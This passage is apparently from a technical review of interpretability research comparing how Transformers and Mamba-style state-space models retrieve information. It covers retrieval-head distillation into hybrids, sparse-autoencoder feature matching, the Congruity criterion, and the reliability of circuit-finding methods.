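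They then put Llama's own layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but replacing layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%, closing half of the 34-point gap. Replacing only the aggregate head in that layer raised the score to 44%, and also replacing a second head gave the full 50%.

This shows that a Mamba-2 layer trained alone copies the aggregate heads worse than any other part of Llama. But an SSM can do well on MMLU without attention, since the ordinary version of Llamba-8B, whose layers were also trained together, has none and scores 60.7%. Joint training therefore recovered more of the gap than the two heads did, perhaps by spreading the aggregation over many weaker heads. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 retrieval heads in that version, MMLU accuracy fell by less than three points.

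### Keeping only the heads that retrieve

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, turned these findings into a way to design hybrids. Most hybrids have attention layers at regular intervals. Here the trained Transformer determines where attention stays:

1. Disable each attention head in the Transformer in turn and measure how far accuracy falls on the word–number list.
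2. Keep the heads with the largest effect and replace all the others with Mamba-2 heads.
3. Train the resulting hybrid to imitate the Transformer, first layer by layer and then as a whole.

They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads, and trained the student on 12 billion tokens of text. With no attention, the student reached 49.2% of the original model's average score on five retrieval-heavy benchmarks. It reached 88.3% with five heads and 95.0% with ten, or 2% of the total. Further heads added little. Every version, including the one without attention, matched the original on the knowledge tasks. With ten of 336 heads, the Qwen2.5-1.5B student reached 96.4%.

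The averages slightly overstate the recovery, because one of the five benchmarks is the word–number list that Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without it, ten heads give 92.7% for Llama and 95.0% for Qwen. The benefit also varied by benchmark. In Llama, ten heads raised SWDE from 27.7% to 71.1%, close to the original model's 78.6%, but raised MMLU only from 39.2% to 42.1%, less than half the way to the original's 46.0%.

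For numbers of two bytes and heads of width 64, the memory in bytes that a hybrid needs for its recurrent states and its stored keys and values is

M = N_SSM × 64 × d × 2 + N_KV × 64 × 2 × 2 × L,

where d is the state size, L is the number of tokens, and N_KV is the number of heads that store their own keys and values. Each retained head adds 256 bytes per token. Bick and colleagues also found that the states can be smaller once attention does the retrieval. With 20 heads, reducing the state size from 64 to 8 lowered the retrieval score from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original, and reducing it to 4 lowered it to 81.0%.

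The table compares versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The formula was used to calculate the memory figures for the hybrids with 10 heads and state size 64, both hybrids with 20 heads, and the version without attention.

| Attention kept | Heads | State size | Retrieval score (% of original) | Memory at 4,096 tokens (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 512 | none | 100 | 134.2 |
| Eight full layers | 256 | 64 | 99.7 | 69.2 |
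| Four full layers | 128 | 64 | 89.3–98.3 | 35.8 |
| Top retrieval heads | 20 | 64 | 95.8 | 25.0 |
| Top retrieval heads | 20 | 8 | 90.0 | 21.5 |
| Top retrieval heads | 10 | 64 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Top retrieval heads | 10 | 8 | not reported | 11.0 |
| None | 0 | 64 | 49.2 | 4.2 |

Bick and colleagues advertise a recovery of over 95%, from a model with a state size of 64, and a memory saving of five to six times compared with other hybrids, from a different model with a state size of 8. They report no accuracy for ten heads with the smaller state. With the larger state, the ten-head version still uses less than half as much memory at 4,096 tokens as the hybrid with four full attention layers. At 128 tokens it would use slightly more than the original Transformer, because its states take up over 4 MB however short the text is.

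The ten retained heads are 2% of the original model's heads, but they need about 8% of its memory for keys and values. This is because groups of four heads share their keys and values in the original model, whereas each retained head stores its own.

Choosing heads by their function clearly uses attention heads more efficiently than spacing layers evenly. The hybrids with four attention layers all have the same number of heads, but their retrieval scores differ by nine points depending on which layers Bick and colleagues kept. An engineer who does not know where the retrieval heads are therefore has to keep enough layers to be fairly sure of including them. However, four well-chosen full layers reach 98.3%, more than the ten selected heads, so a designer who needs the highest accuracy may still prefer full layers.

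After training, Bick and colleagues disabled each head of the 20-head student to see whether attention still did the retrieval. Disabling a head lowered accuracy on the word–number list below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads, but for only five of the 492 Mamba-2 heads. But disabling one of those five reduced accuracy to 1.6%, about as low as disabling the most important attention heads did. The student thus depends on at least one recurrent head for retrieval, and a designer who ranked only the attention heads would have missed it.

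Both original models have fewer than two billion parameters. Bick and colleagues leave open whether so few heads are enough in larger models, and whether the word–number list finds the heads needed for questions that combine several facts from the text.

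## Judging whether two models share a mechanism

Bick and colleagues conclude that Transformers and SSMs retrieve information by the same mechanism, while Arora and colleagues at first concluded that they do not. They disagreed partly because they described the models at different levels. Even researchers who agree on a level need a criterion for calling two mechanisms the same. It must allow some differences, because two separately trained networks never have identical activations, but it must also require more than a similarity all these models share, such as using earlier tokens to predict the next.

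Two criteria between these extremes are detailed enough to test. One is whether the models represent matching features. The other is whether the models differ more from each other than each differs from altered versions of itself.

### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning, and Mamba has no direct counterpart to the neurons in a Transformer's MLP. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both problems. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

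fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ), x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Each i indexes a feature, fᵢ is its strength at the current token, and dᵢ is the vector it contributes. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as digits or a certain prefix.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M. The two models share a tokenizer and training data. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE with 24,576 features for each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, and recorded every feature's strength on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose strength correlated best with it:

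ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(fᵢ in Pythia, fⱼ in Mamba).

The average was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret on its own, so they ran two more comparisons. Comparing the original Pythia model with a second one trained from a different random seed gave 0.76. Comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model gave 0.81. Even a model compared with itself falls 0.19 short of a perfect match, because SAE training is partly random. Retraining the model lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more.

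This is good evidence that the two models represent mostly the same things. The architectural gap may be slightly larger than 0.02, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features for each match. The average also depends heavily on simple features. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as punctuation marks, which any model can recognise from its input. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and the same decline appeared between the two Pythia models.

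Feature matching is weaker evidence about mechanism. When Attention and Mamba solve AR, both produce a vector at the last token that represents the answer, 3. An SAE could find a matching "3" feature in each model, even though one model computes the answer with two layers and the other with one.

### The one-token offset in Mamba

For this reason, Wang and colleagues also traced how the pretrained Mamba model performs induction. They used path patching, a form of interchange intervention in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. To take the string A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C as an example, they first replaced the state just before the final C with the state from a string that had a different digit in place of 3. The model's score for 3 fell most when they replaced the state in layer 17. Within that layer, the convolution's output mattered most at F, the token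 after the value 3. The convolution's inputs at C and at 3 both affected the answer.

Layer 17 therefore combines C and 3 at F and stores them in its state, from which the final C can retrieve 3. Wang and colleagues, who found this in a pretrained model, call it the off-by-one motif because a Transformer links the two tokens one position earlier, at 3. More than a year later, Arora and colleagues used a different method and found the same offset in nine of their ten small Mamba models, which were trained only on recall.

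Bick and colleagues found the two steps of retrieval in separate layers, but this pretrained Mamba does both in one layer when the key and value are adjacent. This suggests that the separation depends on the distance between key and value, and not only on pretraining. Model size could also matter, because Mamba-130M is far smaller than Falcon-Mamba-7B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm. They compared the two circuits by inspection and acknowledge that they did not measure the similarity.

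### Similar activations, different functions?

A later comparison appears to contradict this. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that Mamba and Transformer circuits have an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and that only 5% of features are transferable between the architectures. They conclude that features that look similar often encode different information.

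The two studies could both be right. Activation similarity concerns when a feature is active, while functional similarity presumably concerns what it does. Suppose each model has a feature that is active at line breaks. One might raise the probability of a capital letter, while the other might help its model count items in a list. Their activations would correlate almost perfectly, but disabling them would have different effects. Wang and colleagues measured only the correlation between their matched features.

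However, the three numbers are too poorly specified to support this reading. They appear in one paragraph of an appendix, without formulas, and are not among the metrics that Mohan and colleagues define in their main text. A reader cannot tell whether "transferable" means that a feature from one model works when inserted into the other, or only that it passes some similarity threshold. The paragraph also gives no value for two Transformers trained from different seeds. If such a pair also shared only 5% of its features, the figure would not reflect a difference in architecture.

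The two studies also use the word "feature" differently. Wang and colleagues expanded each vector of 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Mohan and colleagues used an SAE that compresses 768 numbers into 230, then learned a dictionary of 512 components from the result. They used GPT-2 Small trained on Wikitext-2 as the Transformer for comparison, so any difference may not come from the architectures alone.

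The 0.78 therefore does not confirm the earlier 0.74, nor does the 0.23 refute it. The earlier figure deserves more weight because it has a formula and two baselines. To measure functional similarity, a researcher could disable each feature of a matched pair in its own model and correlate the changes in the two models' predictions. The same test on two seeds of one architecture would provide a baseline.

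### Congruity: comparing models without explaining them

Feature matching looks at one feature at a time. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for whole models. They call a description of how a model solves a task an interpretation, and any network that the description fits an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Researchers can test this approximately without knowing either interpretation, using an algorithm called Congruity:

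1. In each model, find components that do not affect its performance on the task, and change or disable some of them. The altered model should still solve the task in the same way. Draw two such versions of each model, h₁ and h₁* from the first and h₂ and h₂* from the second.
2. Run the versions on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Check whether h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂. Score 1 if so and 0 if not. The distance between two versions is the error that remains when a linear map predicts the activations of one from those of the other, in both directions.
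4. Do the same for h₂, comparing its distance to h₂* with its distance to h₁.
5. Repeat for n rounds and add up the scores to get s. Then

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models work alike, a version of the other model should be closer about half the time. Each round then contributes 1 on average, and Congruity is 1. If versions of the same model are always closer, each round contributes 2, and Congruity is 0. A total of 190 after 100 rounds gives a Congruity of 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1.

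Sun and Toneva tested the algorithm on models whose solutions they already knew. Each model decides whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. They converted each solution into a Transformer, then generated 100 variants that use the same solution but have different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them.

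Congruity was much higher between variants of one solution than between different solutions, averaging 0.43 among sorting solutions but 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two solutions are, as well as whether they are identical, at least for models built to specification.

They then tested pretrained models on sentences about John and Mary like those Zhang and Nanda used. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium complete such sentences with the same circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten versions of each model by changing components outside these circuits, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M scored as equivalent to Pythia-2.8B, which suggests that researchers could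 sometimes study a small model in place of a large one. Two pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva's explanation for this is speculative.

The agreement with the circuit studies is encouraging, but two families are too few to show that Congruity detects mechanisms. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and in how they encode positions, and either difference could make activations more alike within a family. A better test would include two models of the same architecture that work differently. Arora and colleagues have such a pair in Mamba, which solves ATR by two-layer induction without convolutions and usually by direct retrieval with them. The test could also include Attention and Based, which have different architectures but both solve AR by induction.

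### What a Congruity score depends on

Two models can also score near 1 when they are easy to tell apart. If the versions of the first model are nearly identical and those of the second are scattered widely around them, h₁ is always closest to h₁*, but h₂ is always closer to h₁ than to h₂*. Each round contributes 1 + 0, so Congruity is 1. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal this.

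The score also depends on how much the researcher changes in the first step. After very small changes, h₁ and h₁* are almost the same network, so any other model will lose the comparison, even one with the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva say the choice of changes determines the level at which Congruity compares the models. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the researchers altered their models in similar ways.

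A middling score also doesn't measure the percentage of shared mechanism. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. They used the congruity for all tokens together, 0.48, as the baseline. They took only values well above it, such as those for closing brackets and full stops, as evidence of a similar process.

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds on the distance between interpretations, D. It is the furthest that any implementation of one interpretation lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Let r be the distance between the two models' activations. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the greatest distances between implementations of the same interpretation, so that a vague interpretation has a large κ. If e and e′ collect the approximation errors, then

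(r − e)/(λ + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e′,

where λ measures how strongly a small change in the circuit can change the activations. According to the lower bound, very different activations imply different interpretations, as long as e and λ are small. The upper bound gives a weaker guarantee of sameness. Even when r is zero, D can be as large as κ₁ + κ₂, so similar activations imply similar interpretations only if both interpretations are precise.

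The bounds are less useful for some models relevant here, because e becomes large unless a linear map can predict the output well from each layer's activations. After one layer on AR, the final C contains the answer in Mamba but not in Attention, so a researcher who recorded only the last token would get almost no guarantee for Attention.

All the experiments used Transformers. The algorithm needs only components that researchers can change and activations they can compare, and SSMs have both. But researchers can't interpret an SSM's score until someone repeats the calibration on SSMs with known solutions.

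### Several explanations can fit one network

Both criteria assume there is a definite mechanism to compare. Méloux and colleagues question this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). According to Sun and Toneva's summary of their result, several circuits can carry out one algorithm, and several algorithms can describe one circuit. This affects both researchers who look for a candidate algorithm in the network and those who isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

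A very small network illustrates the problem. It reads two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, computes u = a + b, and answers "yes" if u is 1. One explanation is that it counts the ones and checks whether there is exactly one. Another is that it computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers "yes" if only the first is true. An interchange intervention on u, which replaces its value with the value from a run on another input pair, has exactly the effect that both explanations predict, so it confirms both.

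Similarly, if one explanation fits a Transformer and a different one fits an SSM, the two models may still work alike, because both explanations might fit both models. A fair comparison tests each explanation on each model, as Arora and colleagues did on AR. The explanation that places a link at the value token between the layers fitted Attention but not Mamba, so the models differ at that level.

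Sun and Toneva address this problem by comparing whole sets of implementations instead of single circuits. The researcher no longer has to choose one explanation, but now has to decide which alterations count as preserving the mechanism. If any mapping between explanation and network were allowed, almost any explanation would fit. In the small network, a stricter rule could require "at least one" and "both" to correspond to separate parts that a researcher can change independently. The second explanation would then fail, because the network has only u.

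### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Two methods can pick out different components even when researchers agree on what they are looking for. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) shows this in Mamba-2. In Mamba models, a gate sets how strongly each token writes to the state. Some gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the beginning of a text, a pattern Jiang and Zhang call the state sink.

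One study selected two sets of heads. Set A contains the heads whose gates respond to the beginning-of-text marker but not to newlines or the other kinds of token tested. Set B contains the most strongly activated heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 heads in set B were also in set A. The study silenced each set and compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise from silencing the same number of random heads. It then silenced only the heads that were in one set but not the other.

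The table gives the extra loss in nats, measured on WikiText-2. A negative number means the chosen heads mattered less than random ones.

| Model | Where the loss was measured | Set A | Set B | Only in A | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | First eight tokens of a text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B | Newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B | First eight tokens of a text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
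| 2.7B | Newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both complete sets matter in every row. A researcher who used only one method could have called its result the circuit for boundary tokens, and a test with random heads would have seemed to confirm that claim.

Jiang and Zhang conclude that the location of the effect is not unique. The last two columns support a slightly weaker claim in most cases. Newlines in the larger model are the only case where each method found important heads that the other missed. In the other three rows, the heads that one of the methods found and the other did not are no more important than random heads. In those rows, one method missed important heads, but the two methods did not find alternative circuits.

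The experiment also shows that knowing what a component responds to is not enough to tell what it does. Jiang and Zhang chose the heads in set A by their gate signal, but altering the part of that signal that depends on the current token changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Another group of heads responded to the beginning-of-text marker and to newlines in nearly the same way as set A, but silencing them did not have the same effects. The cosine similarity was about 0.9, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for comparable random heads. Feature matching and Congruity both rely on similar activations, so either could wrongly suggest that two models share a mechanism.

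The heads in set A matter for more than the first few tokens. When Jiang and Zhang silenced them in the larger model, it went from finding a fact in a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials to finding it in none. Silencing other heads with equally strong gate activity left retrieval intact.

They did not see this problem in four Pythia models or in the original Mamba, where each channel has its own gate. They suggest that it arises when many channels share a gate, as in Mamba-2, but this is only a hypothesis because the models also differ in training data and state size. To address the problem, they locate the components again by a different method and then silence the heads on which the methods disagree, which takes only two extra runs.

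### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A circuit can also pass the usual tests yet reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests two requirements that researchers often take for granted. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same components matter on every example of a task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others.

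One study examined five Transformers with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice questions and sentences about John and Mary. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it scored all components with two fast approximations to activation patching (EAP-IG and RelP). The top-scoring 10% of components formed the circuit for that example. Components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit.

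Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for A is

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks.

If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is only 5 points. Li and Subramani calculated both measures for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for circuits made of single MLP neurons.

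| Units of the circuit | Method | Median consistency (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to a task, whereas circuits of neurons are task-specific but change with almost every example. SAE features behaved much like neurons in the one model where the researchers tried them.

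Circuits for different tasks probably share large components because every task needs some of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block might still do something specific for each task, which removing the whole block cannot detect.

Shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. An earlier study found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of their attention heads and cited this as evidence of a common algorithm. But Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. Similarly, if a Transformer and an SSM both seem to depend on their middle layers for recall, the reason may be that those layers are important for everything the models do.

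The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect on which components the circuits contained. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So if one group analysed a Transformer with EAP-IG and another analysed an SSM with RelP, the circuits could look very different even if the models worked alike.

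Researchers can address low specificity by testing a second task that should not need the mechanism. Bick and colleagues did this with the gather head in Llama and found that removing it hurt performance on MMLU but not on the knowledge tasks. Checking consistency requires results for individual examples, since an average can hide a mechanism that the model uses on only some of them.

### Checks for a claim of difference

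A claim that two architectures work differently needs a baseline comparison of models within each architecture, because runs with different seeds can also learn different mechanisms. In the feature comparison, retraining Pythia changed the match more than switching to Mamba did, so researchers without the second Pythia model might have attributed the whole shortfall to the architecture. For mechanisms found by intervention, researchers should compare how often each mechanism appears in each architecture. Nearly all the successful Attention models linked the key to the value at the value token, compared with one in ten of the Mamba models examined. The architectures differ in this respect, even though not every pair of models does.

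Researchers should also run the same tests on both models, using the same method to locate components and searching equally thoroughly. Failing to find a step in one model is evidence that the step is absent only if the search could have found it there, and the tests between layers in Mamba could not have. As a control, researchers can build the missing step into a model, for instance by setting the weights of a small Mamba by hand, and check that the test detects it.

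Researchers should then check that the result holds when they locate the mechanism in a second way. On AR, they could test which activations are necessary as well as which are sufficient. If the two tests identify different tokens, researchers should intervene separately on the tokens that only one test identified, just as Jiang and Zhang silenced the heads on which their methods differed.

Finally, the claim should name the part responsible for the mechanism, and replacing that part should change the mechanism. Okpekpe and Orvieto nearly ran this test when they added a convolution to a single attention layer, but they measured only accuracy. Interventions on the modified layer could show whether it makes the link at the value token, as ordinary Attention does, or one token later, as Mamba usually does.
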